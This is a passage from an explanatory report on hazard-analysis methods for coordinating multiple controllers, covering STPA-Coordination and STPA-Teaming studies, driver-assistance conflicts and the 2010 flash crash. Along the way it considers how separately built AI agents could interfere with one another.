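Johnson added steps to both methods and called the results STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination. With STPA-Coordination, an analyst looks for ways that poor coordination could lead to unsafe control actions, guided by four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on. With CAST-Coordination, the analyst looks for the same flaws in a past accident. Johnson tested it on a 2003 Patriot friendly-fire incident. The thesis's abstract does not name the aircraft, and the description fits either the Tornado or the F/A-18.

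The elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding, according to Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, who applied the method to drones. An analyst of the Tornado accident could use these five to ask the following questions:

| Element | General question | Question about the Tornado |
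|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may direct whom, and do both sides know it? | Who could have ordered the battery to hold fire, and could they have reached it in time? |
| Communication | Do messages arrive, and can the recipient handle them? | Did the query reach the Tornado, and could its transponder answer? |
| Feedback | Will a controller find out that an action or message has failed? | How could the Tornado's crew have discovered that they were not answering queries? |
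| Predictability | Can each side anticipate what the other will do? | Did the battery's crew know when and where returning aircraft would descend? |
| Common understanding | Do both sides have compatible pictures of the situation? | Why did the battery's crew see an attack when the Tornado's crew saw a routine return to base? |

The questions overlap, but they suggest different remedies. A more reliable transponder would improve communication. A test query before the aircraft came within range would improve feedback, because the crew would learn of the fault in time to respond. An agreed corridor for returning aircraft would improve predictability, even if the transponder failed.

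The corridor also illustrates the distinction between coordination and communication, which *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) takes from Johnson's thesis. An aircraft and a battery that both respect the corridor are coordinating, although they exchange no messages. Conversely, the Zurich air traffic controller's orders reached the Tupolev but did not coordinate it with the Boeing.

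### How the results compared

Johnson compared the friendly-fire analysis with the official government accident reports and concluded that CAST-Coordination had advantages in identifying what influenced the accident and in generating recommendations. The second case study covered the planned integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, for which an official functional hazard analysis already existed. In this type of analysis, analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system, such as keeping aircraft apart, were lost or went wrong. Johnson found that STPA-Coordination gave additional insights into hazardous coordination scenarios and led to more recommendations. The thesis describes the quantitative and qualitative results of both studies as promising.

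The second comparison is more persuasive because Johnson was looking for hazards in uncrewed aircraft in advance. An investigator who returns to an accident years later knows the outcome and can build on the official reports, so a new method would probably add something. In both studies, though, Johnson had designed the new method. A method that prompts analysts with nine elements also tends to produce a longer list of scenarios than one that doesn't. To show that the longer list is better, someone would need to check how many of the extra scenarios matter and whether the official analysis contained any that the new method missed.

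Pennington and colleagues later applied STPA-Coordination to a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, and entered the analysis into engineering modelling software. The modelling took 54 hours for one use case, and the later steps demanded more creativity and knowledge of the system. Shea (2025), in *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements*, followed a small uncrewed aircraft through two stages of a US defence project. The analysis produced 41 design considerations for the preliminary design review and 78 for the critical design review, which comes later, when the design is more detailed. The method gave designers plenty to consider, but these counts don't measure how much safer the aircraft became.

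### Teams of people and machines

*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), published in the 2026 volume of *Safety Science*, extends the work to teams of people and autonomous systems. Stensrud and colleagues cite it for applications to air combat and human-autonomy teams, and credit it with showing that the method can model complex interactions between human and AI agents. The method must be able to represent such interactions to find hazards in them, but this ability does not establish how many hazards the analysis finds or misses.

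Johnson co-wrote both papers by Pennington and colleagues and was Shea's thesis adviser, so the study by Stensrud and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, is useful as an outside application. It also draws on observations of people at work, made during a five-day course that certifies operators of Valkyrie, a system of surveillance and reconnaissance drones. The course consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flights. Operators controlled up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and monitored what the drones found, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

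The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, instructors' debriefs and observers' notes. They focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted the first, but the operators completed the second despite low cloud and poor visibility. The researchers then modelled who controlled what, looked for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements, and turned the results into loss scenarios and design constraints.

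They found that operators sometimes could not tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, particularly when the two were swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but with several drones in the air there were sometimes too many, and operators missed things or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue with a task.

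That uncertainty could be dangerous even if no drone failed. An operator who wrongly believes a drone has dropped its task might send a second drone into the same area, or might leave the area unwatched if they wrongly believe the drone is continuing.

Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer displays of task status and command authority, training with more varied scenarios, and stronger fail-safe software. They conclude that these measures directly improved predictability, clarity about authority, and the alignment of people and machines. But in their results they present the design changes as proposals, and they report no before-and-after measurements. They also found breakdowns under all nine elements, often several at once. This may mean that coordination in the course was fragile in every respect, or that the elements are so broad that almost any difficulty would fit one of them.

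### Coordination without a common organisation

In each of these cases, the parties shared some organisation. Different manufacturers built the Patriot and the Tornado, and different countries operated them, but both served in one coalition that could plan routes and set rules for firing. The Norwegian operators took the same course and used the same interface but still misjudged each other's authority.

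Human teams rely on more than formal organisation. According to *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), people who work together must be able to predict one another, which depends on shared knowledge and assumptions. They also have a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to support coordination, align their goals to some degree, and repair misunderstandings. Companies whose agents meet by chance have made no such agreement. If the agents are bidding against each other, a company may even benefit from its agent being hard to predict.

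Authority is the element that most clearly depends on a common organisation, because a company cannot give anyone the right to stop a counterpart agent. Common understanding is also hard for one side to establish alone. An agent can ask its counterpart to restate an agreement in different words, which may reveal that the two mean different things by "reserved". However, a language model may restate the agreement correctly and still act against it.

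Communication and feedback are easier to check. A company can send test messages to a counterpart agent and see whether the replies arrive and make sense. It can also test its own agent alone by withholding a reply or sending a garbled one and seeing how the agent responds. The equivalent test for the Patriot would have been to simulate a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, which requires no help from the aircraft's manufacturer.

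Predictability falls in between. A company could record how another company's agent responds to delays, refusals and unanswered offers, and use those records to predict what the agent will do, at least until the other company updates its model.

Suppose one company's security agent asks every unfamiliar program on a shared server to identify itself and shuts down any that does not answer. Another company's backup agent cannot answer, so the security agent stops it halfway through a backup. The first company could find this hazard without knowing anything about the backup agent, by asking which harmless programs might not answer. Choosing a safe response is harder, because waiting for a reply gives a real intruder more time. The company could have its agent pause unidentified programs instead of shutting them down, but it would need to know whether the other company's backup can tolerate a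 pause.

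## Crewed and uncrewed aircraft: finding unsafe combinations of actions

A security agent that stops an unidentified program is doing its job, and a backup agent that leaves a query unanswered usually does no harm. The backup fails only when both happen. Standard STPA examines one controller's action at a time, so an analyst studying the security agent would find this hazard only if they thought to include the backup agent's failure to answer in the context.

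In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Andrew Kopeikin, another of Leveson's doctoral students at MIT, developed a procedure for finding unsafe combinations of actions. He tried the method, an extension of STPA called STPA-Teaming, on crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones.

Aircraft designers would like machines to work together as human teams do, by agreeing on roles, handing over tasks and keeping one another informed. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) lists concepts such as drone swarms, airliners with a single pilot, and mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. None of these was in service at the time.

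### Seven dimensions of interaction

Kopeikin and colleagues describe any interaction between controllers along seven dimensions. The last two columns of this table show how these dimensions apply to the Überlingen collision and the stranded rental cars.

| Dimension | Possible values | The two TCAS units | Anti-theft device and ferry crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human-human, human-machine or machine-machine | Machine-machine | Human-machine |
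| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, or a mixture | Peers | Peers |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative | Mixed |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Local: linked to each other but not to Zurich | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or prediction alone | Messages | Observation |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed | Ad hoc |
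| Origins | Designed together or "meet in field" | Designed together | Met in the field |

Origins, intent and information exchange matter most for agents from different companies. Suppose a fire service's helicopter is dropping water on a wildfire while a drone flies nearby. If one contractor built both aircraft, an analyst can look up how the drone reacts when the helicopter approaches. If the drone belongs to a power company inspecting its lines, the fire service has to manage without the drone's design. Goodwill between the makers doesn't remove this difficulty. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that cars must interact to drive cooperatively, yet may come from different companies.

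The power company's intent is mixed. It wants to avoid a collision but also to finish its inspection, so its drone may give way later than the helicopter's crew expect. A drone operator who wanted to disrupt the firefighting would be adversarial and could choose the moment when the drone would do the most harm, so an analyst could not dismiss a dangerous combination of actions as an unlikely coincidence.

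The crew get the earliest warning from a message that the drone is "entering the drop zone", provided that both sides mean the same area. Watching for the drone needs no shared vocabulary, but by the time the crew see it, it may already be in their way. If they can neither communicate with the drone nor see it, they have to predict its movements, perhaps from a flight plan that the power company filed that morning, without knowing whether the plan has since changed.

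These dimensions also affect one another. Messages, for instance, are less reliable when the sender gains by misleading the recipient.

### Nine collaborative dynamics

The dimensions describe how the controllers are arranged. For what the controllers do within that arrangement, Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish nine dynamics, which are a different list from the nine elements in Kip Johnson's STPA-Coordination. In plain terms, they are roughly as follows:

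| Dynamic | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent with one another |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other without one commanding the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies a part of the loop that another lacks, such as feedback |
| Shared authority | Several controllers can take the same action |
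| Transfer of authority | One controller hands an action over to another |
| Dynamic authority | The division of permitted actions changes during operation |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The question of who supervises whom changes during operation |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear |

Several of these would arise if two maintenance companies' AI agents shared a store of spare parts. Both agents have authority to reorder, so when stock runs low they may both order the same expensive pump. They may also lack cognitive alignment if one counts all the pumps on the shelf and the other subtracts those already promised to a customer. If the first company's agent hands responsibility for ordering to the second's, each agent's records may for a time show the other as responsible. Even if the two companies settle all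 this, a third company's agent can join later without knowing what they agreed.

In ordinary STPA diagrams, a line between two controllers does not show which of these dynamics is present. Kopeikin therefore built them into a general diagram for teams, in which each controller has models of the process, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment. Distinguishing collaborators from other controllers is useful here because the power company's drone affects the fire service's work without belonging to its team.

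To see whether designers use these dynamics, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. These included formation flying, drone light shows, planned swarms, and a pair of aircraft with ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. They found that designers were building the dynamics into their systems, and that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying.

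They caution that the sample does not represent all systems. The difference between planned and existing systems may also partly reflect how each kind reaches the literature. Designers can make a proposed system as elaborate as they like, but a system in service has had to pass certification. The sample does show that the nine dynamics are more than theoretical categories, but not how often any of them leads to an accident.

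### Sixteen combinations of two actions

Now suppose the drone belongs to the fire service and can also carry water. The helicopter and the drone can each enter the drop zone and can each watch the firefighters on the ground. The two hazards are that both aircraft are in the drop zone (C, for collision) and that neither is watching the firefighters (U, for unwatched).

With two controllers that can each give or withhold two actions, there are four choices to make, so the number of combinations is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Kopeikin and colleagues list them in 16 rows, which also fit into a square:

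| | Drone does neither | Drone enters | Drone watches | Drone does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helicopter does neither** | U | U | – | – |
| **Helicopter enters** | U | C and U | – | C |
| **Helicopter watches** | – | – | – | – |
| **Helicopter does both** | – | C | – | C |

Seven of the 16 combinations are hazardous. The drone routinely enters the zone as part of its work, and the table shows that whether this is safe depends on the helicopter. An analyst could reach the same result in a standard analysis by writing "while the helicopter is in the zone" as the context of the drone's action. But the table covers the other aircraft's choices even if the analyst hasn't thought of them.

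Kopeikin's procedure looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Here the unwatched firefighters are a gap, and two aircraft in the zone are an overlap. A mismatch could arise even in a combination that the table marks as safe, if the drone is assigned to watch the firefighters but its camera cannot see through smoke.

For unsafe timing, Kopeikin and colleagues use a separate table of eight rows. It records which controller first starts or ends its action. Suppose that neither aircraft may be in the drop zone unless the other is watching the firefighters. The eight rows then look like this:

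| The helicopter | before the drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| starts to enter | starts to watch | Unsafe |
| starts to enter | stops watching | Safe only if the drone was already watching |
| leaves | starts to watch | Unsafe |
| leaves | stops watching | Right order for the end of the drop |
| starts to watch | starts to enter | Right order for the start of the drop |
| starts to watch | leaves | Safe only if the helicopter began before the drone entered |
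| stops watching | starts to enter | Unsafe |
| stops watching | leaves | Unsafe |

The rows lead to the constraint that watching must begin before the other aircraft enters and continue until it has left. The analyst can ask the same question about a single action that passes from one aircraft to the other. In a handover from the helicopter, the drone should start watching before the helicopter stops, but it must not enter the drop zone until the helicopter has left. Any general rule about whether handovers should overlap would therefore be dangerous for one of the two actions.

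### How abstraction reduces the search

The square works for two aircraft, but the number of combinations grows quickly as aircraft are added. If N controllers can each give or withhold M actions, there are 2^(NM) combinations. Five aircraft with four actions each have 2^20, or about a million. Ten have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and an analyst who spent one second on each would need almost 35,000 years. That estimate leaves out timing and includes only one context per combination.

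In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2020) rejects such brute-force searches in general and recommends starting with an abstract description of the system, then adding detail in stages. Kopeikin's algorithm also uses abstraction and automates part of the work. The following sequence illustrates the principle with the fire service's aircraft, but it doesn't follow Kopeikin's exact steps.

1. The analyst treats the whole team as one controller and asks, for each action, whether anybody takes it. With four actions there are 2^4 = 16 cases, whether the team has ten aircraft or a hundred. With the two actions in the example there are only four.
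2. The analyst judges each case. If nobody watches the firefighters, the case is hazardous whoever else is flying, so there is no need to list the ways in which each aircraft could be doing something else. If a case is safe whoever acts, the analyst can drop it.
3. The analyst splits the cases whose result depends on how many aircraft act. "Somebody enters the drop zone" becomes "one aircraft enters" and "several aircraft enter", which separates the normal drop from the overlap.
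4. The analyst names individual aircraft only where their differences matter. Ten identical drones can remain a group, but a drone whose camera cannot see through smoke needs its own entry.
5. The analyst repeats the exercise for the order in which actions start and end.

A computer can easily generate the cases and track which ones still need attention, but someone who understands firefighting has to decide whether each one is hazardous.

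The risk is dropping a case too early. With ten aircraft and four actions, the single case "somebody takes each of the four actions" contains 99.6% of the 1.1 trillion detailed combinations, including nearly all the overlaps. An analyst who marked it as safe in the second step, because the team seemed to have everything covered, would lose those overlaps without noticing. Treating ten drones as identical is risky for the same reason, since one of them may be running older software.

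Other omissions come from the list of actions, because splitting cannot reveal an action that the analyst never included. The tables record whether and in what order the aircraft act, but not how strongly. For example, two aircraft may each drop a safe amount of water on the same slope and together start a mudslide. To catch this, the analyst would have to list small and large drops as different actions, which increases the number of combinations again.

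### From a combination to its causes

Kopeikin and colleagues use loss scenarios to explain how unsafe combinations could come about. They begin each set of scenarios with a combination and first ask what control decisions inside the team could have produced it. They then look for causes within each controller, in the nine dynamics, and elsewhere. They treat faulty commands, faulty feedback and the physical process much as in standard STPA.

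Both aircraft could enter the drop zone at the same time for several reasons. The cause might be within one controller, for example if the drone has an outdated map of the zone or the crew are too busy to look at their display. It might also be in the transfer of authority. If the crew lend the zone to the drone for ten minutes, they might count from when they send the message, while the drone counts from when it receives it. Lost connectivity could widen this difference, because if a ridge blocks the message for three minutes, the drone's time ends three minutes later than the crew expect. Wind could also push the drone into the zone even if both sides had the time right.

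Standard STPA can also find causes of this sort. Kopeikin and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2021 analysis in which a person has to approve plans that software draws up for a group of uncrewed aircraft. The unsafe control action is that the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. In the scenario, the software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. The analysts found this interaction failure without a table of combinations. Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) studied a similar arrangement of one person and several aircraft in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Kopeikin argues for a new method because STPA gives too little guidance on collaboration, so finding such a scenario depends too much on the analyst.

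The case study supports this argument to some extent. Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that already had a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. Those findings are useful because the system is military and still in design. But, as with Kip Johnson's studies, the method's inventor made the comparison and could build on the earlier analysis. Two teams analysing the system independently, with equal time and a different method each, would have provided better evidence about the method.

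Bishop (2024), also supervised by Leveson, provides a second application in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*. Aircraft that communicate by laser have to keep their beams pointed at each other while both are moving, so neither can maintain the link alone. Bishop used STPA and STPA-Teaming on an early concept and found that the link could be lost through poor coordination as well as failed parts. The analysis produced design recommendations, but nobody had yet built the system to test them. Neogi, who had worked with Kopeikin on the framework, has since turned to electric aircraft that people and machines control together. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, argue that making such operations safe requires relevant, reproducible research.

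Kopeikin also links each result of the analysis to the design decision it depends on. If the designers later let a second aircraft share an action, they can use these links to find the combinations and scenarios to recheck. With a counterpart's aircraft, the analysis would depend on assumptions instead of decisions, and the fire service might never learn that an assumption was no longer true.

### Separate systems in one car

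In the aircraft case study, one analyst could describe the whole team. Cars are closer to the case of separately designed agents, because different groups of engineers often develop the systems that a carmaker puts together. Ten years before Kopeikin's thesis, Placke (2014) developed a method for systems that "may or may not have been developed in a coordinated manner", presented in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*.

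Placke studied three driver-assistance systems: Auto Hold, Engine Idle Stop and Adaptive Cruise Control (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015, *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*). Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car has stopped, so the driver can take a foot off the pedal. Engine Idle Stop switches the engine off while the car is stationary and restarts it when the driver wants to move. Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle in front.

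All three may be active in a traffic queue. When the vehicle in front moves off and Adaptive Cruise Control requests acceleration, Auto Hold may keep the brakes on because it is waiting for the driver to press the accelerator. If Engine Idle Stop is also waiting for the driver, there is no engine power either. The car then blocks the lane, even though each system is following its own rules. On a hill, the car could roll backwards if the brakes released before the engine restarted.

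Placke's method guides engineers towards possible conflicts by reusing the unsafe control actions they have already found for each system. Its first application revealed conflicts that would have prevented the three systems from working successfully on the road. Placke and colleagues say that engineers can find unsafe combinations efficiently without listing or analysing every possible scenario, and that the method therefore scales to systems with many controllers. The case study supports the claim about efficiency better than the claim about scaling, because it covered only three systems.

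A later MIT thesis, *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA* (2016), added software that derives requirements for each vehicle feature and checks whether engineers have resolved the conflicts between features. It also identifies the decisions that design teams must make together. In the traffic queue, for example, the brake and engine teams could each decide many details alone but would have to agree on what counts as a request to move.

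That tool would help companies whose agents interact, because they could keep most of their designs private and negotiate only the joint decisions. But it needs every feature's requirements as input. A carmaker can demand these requirements from its suppliers, and if two suppliers disagree, it can choose between them or leave a feature out. It also knows which systems will be in the car before selling it. Companies whose agents meet in the field have no integrator with these powers.

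### When the counterpart's actions are unknown

The formula 2^(NM) assumes that the analyst can list every controller's actions. The fire service knows almost nothing about the power company's drone, which may be able to hover, land, drop equipment or follow a cable. Each additional action that the drone can give or withhold doubles the number of combinations, though abstraction could deal with that. The bigger problem is that the fire service cannot write down combinations that include actions it does not know about.

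It can still describe the drone by its effects on the shared environment. The drop zone is either free or occupied, whatever the drone is doing there. The helicopter's four choices and these two states give eight combinations:

| | Drop zone free | Drone in drop zone |
|---|---|---|
| **Helicopter does neither** | U | U |
| **Helicopter enters** | U | C and U |
| **Helicopter watches** | – | – |
| **Helicopter does both** | – | C |

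The fire service can complete this table without any information from the power company. It also has to count the firefighters as unwatched whenever the helicopter isn't watching them, even if the drone's camera is pointing their way, because the power company has never agreed to watch anybody. When a counterpart is involved, an analyst should assume that a necessary action won't be taken unless somebody has agreed to take it and can be held to that agreement.

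Part of the timing analysis also still applies. The crew can require that the drone has left before they enter, if they have a way to see it leave. If they rely on predicting when it will leave, the table still shows which order of events is dangerous, but the crew cannot tell which order is occurring.

The analysis loses more in the search for causes, because the fire service can work out why its own crew might enter an occupied zone but can only guess why the drone is there. It also can't impose a constraint on the power company just because the analysis calls for one. Its own constraints therefore have to work whatever the reason for the drone's presence, which makes them more restrictive. For example, a crew that must see that the zone is empty before every drop will lose time even on days when no drone would have come close.

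The new table is complete only for the effects the analyst thought to include. If the drone's transmitter interferes with the helicopter's radio, the firefighters' call for help won't get through, even if the drop zone is free and the crew is watching. The ferry operator had the same problem with the rental cars. It could have listed "cars cannot leave the deck" as an effect without knowing about any anti-theft device, but only if someone had first asked what could stop a working car from starting.

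## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs from different firms can affect one another through the prices and volumes of a shared market, even if they exchange no messages. This happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, during a crash that lasted only minutes. Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, broad share indices fell 5 to 6%, bringing the day's losses to between 9 and 10%. By 3 p.m. most shares had largely recovered. No news explained the sudden fall or the recovery, and traders came to call the episode the flash crash.

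Some shares fell much further than the indices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from about $40 to one cent and back within a few minutes. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary savers, were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues, quotes the report's account at length and uses records from more than 15,000 trading accounts to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their study, so the two accounts are not independent.

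### How volume sped up the selling

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company that Reuters identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. An E-mini is a contract on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company owned shares and sold the contracts to protect itself in case the shares lost value. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the market, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

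The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On an ordinary day, this rule stops a large seller from swamping the market, because the program sells little when volume is low.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to trade very quickly and try to hold little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this category and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The traders could not keep much of what the fund was selling, so they resold it, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. In an early version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) called this "hot potato" trading. Each resale added to the trading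 volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

A simplified example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose investors will buy and keep 900 contracts a minute. Fast traders begin trading contracts with each other, and total volume doubles every minute, but the investors' demand stays the same.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9% | Investors buy and keep | Total left with fast traders |
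|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 900 | 3,600 |

Volume has quadrupled, although no new investors have arrived. By the end of the third minute, the fast traders hold nearly as many contracts as they did at their actual peak. In the fourth minute, the program will try to sell 7,200 contracts, and the price must fall until someone buys them.

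The program's sales add to trading volume, which makes it sell more. Whether this effect grows or dies out depends on how often contracts change hands. If each contract it sells changes hands 5 times within a minute, a sale of 1,000 adds 5,000 to the volume. The program then sells an extra 450 (9% of 5,000) in the next minute and about 200 in the one after, so the effect dies out. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the extra sales are 1,080, then 1,166, and they keep growing. The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.09, or just over 11 trades per contract. The published figures are not enough to determine whether trading on 6 May passed it.

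### Correct data and a wrong process model

In STPA terms, the main loss was that people sold shares for far less than they were worth. The hazard was a market in which sell orders arrived faster than buyers who would keep what they bought. Three kinds of controller had a direct part in it:

| Controller | Action | Feedback | What the feedback left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's program | Sells contracts | Volume over the previous minute | Whether buyers were keeping the contracts |
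| Fast traders' programs | Buy and resell contracts | Prices, trades and the orders closest to the current price | Who was selling, and how much was still to come |
| The futures exchange's safeguard | Pauses trading | The price fall that waiting orders would cause | What was happening to individual shares elsewhere |

The fund's program had a wrong process model in the same sense as the anti-theft device on the ferry. Its data on trading volume were correct, but its rule treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. This is usually a fair approximation, but it failed when much of the volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly, partly because of the program's own sales.

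The fund's program and the fast traders formed a feedback loop without sending each other any messages. The exchange published prices and quantities but not traders' identities. A diagram that shows only messages would therefore omit the loop, just as it would omit the ferry's effect on the cars. To find the loop, an analyst has to include the market as the process that both sets of programs act on, then check which effects of one program reach another as feedback.

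Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that the fast traders had malfunctioned. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. They tended to buy when prices rose and sell when prices fell, and they sold about 2,000 contracts during the sharp drop just before the low. Slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, did trade differently during the crash.

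Each fast-trading firm limited its holdings as a safety measure, to avoid a ruinous loss. When all of the firms were close to their limits, none could absorb the fund's sales. Selling in proportion to volume and refusing to hold many contracts are each acceptable alone, but they are an unsafe combination of control actions.

The fund could have discovered the problem without knowing anyone else's design, by asking what besides willing buyers could make volume rise. It could also have fixed the problem itself, by taking price and time into account as well as volume. The joint report describes an earlier sale of the same size that took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May, because the people and programs in charge of it considered all three.

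AI agents could form the same kind of loop in a shared parcel depot. Suppose one company's agent sends in parcels according to how many scans the depot recorded in the last minute, assuming that each scan means a parcel has left. Another company's agent sends any parcel with an unreadable label round the belt to be scanned again. Congestion makes more labels unreadable, which produces more scans and brings in more parcels. The first company could remove the loop by counting departures instead of scans.

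### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. By then, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the total at the start of the day.

The safeguard that stopped trading, Stop Logic, responds to stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. These orders can set off a chain reaction, since each sale lowers the price and may trigger the next order. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the chief executive of the exchange's owner, CME Group, reports that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about the last 500 milliseconds before trading stopped, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds, as stop orders sold about 400 contracts.

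Stop Logic pauses the market when waiting stop orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then finds a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. On 6 May, trading resumed slightly above the low, and the E-mini rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

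During the five-second pause, there were no new sales to trigger stop orders, fast traders could not pass contracts on, and buyers had time to return. The pause can have had little direct effect on the pace of the fund's program, which measured volume over a full minute. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the low, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, more than twice as fast as before. The pause seems to have worked mainly by bringing back buyers, after which the market could absorb even faster selling.

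One advantage of the pause as a safety constraint was that the exchange could enforce it on every trader in the E-mini without knowing how their programs worked. Another was that it blocked trades while still accepting the orders that the market needed to recover. The parcel depot would need a similarly selective pause that stopped incoming parcels but kept the belt running so that those already inside could leave.

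A pause works less well if it covers only part of the shared environment. At 2:46:10, the New York Stock Exchange halted automatic trading in Accenture under its own rule. Donohue believed that orders then moved to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers and no similar rule. Accenture's share price fell to one cent there within two minutes of the halt. His company, CME Group, had an interest in directing attention to the stock exchanges, but the sequence shows that halting automatic trading on one exchange did not protect Accenture's price.

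### Disputed causes

CME Group (2010) objected to the prominence the joint report gave to the fund's sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. Several market participants quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the sale had caused the crash.

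These figures rule out the possibility that the fund pushed the market down by itself. They are weaker evidence against a loop, in which other traders would make most of the sales. In a surge, the selling rule would produce roughly the 5% figure. If volume doubles every minute, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume accounts for only 4.5% of the current minute's. CME Group also defended the fund's orders as designed to adapt to "market liquidity" by following volume. But liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price, and volume was a poor guide to it that afternoon.

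Accounts also differ on how much pressure the fund's orders put on the price. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data, found that about half of its orders were the kind that sell immediately at the best available price.

The US government later blamed a second seller. CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind the crash. According to the indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice (2015), he used an automated program to place large sell orders at several prices, creating a false appearance of supply that was meant to make other traders react. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing. It amounts to deliberately corrupting other controllers' feedback, and it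 too requires no message to any particular program.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, as CFTC (2016) announced. He received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but it did not settle whether he caused the crash. Even the CFTC's head of enforcement, quoted in elEconomista's *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 flash crash*, called the imbalance of orders only "one of the conditions" that led to it.

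In another study titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the claim on the full record of E-mini orders. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell orders, Sarao's typical amount, at the price levels he used would move the price by little more than 0.0001% over the next five seconds, whereas the market fell about 5%. Similar imbalances had also appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an indirect effect, in which some programs reacted to the distant orders and their reaction drove other traders out of the market.

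Other researchers put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents evidence suggesting that this arbitrage broke down and left the fund dependent on buyers in a single market. The breakdown began about a minute before the pause. According to an INSEAD Knowledge account of the research, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

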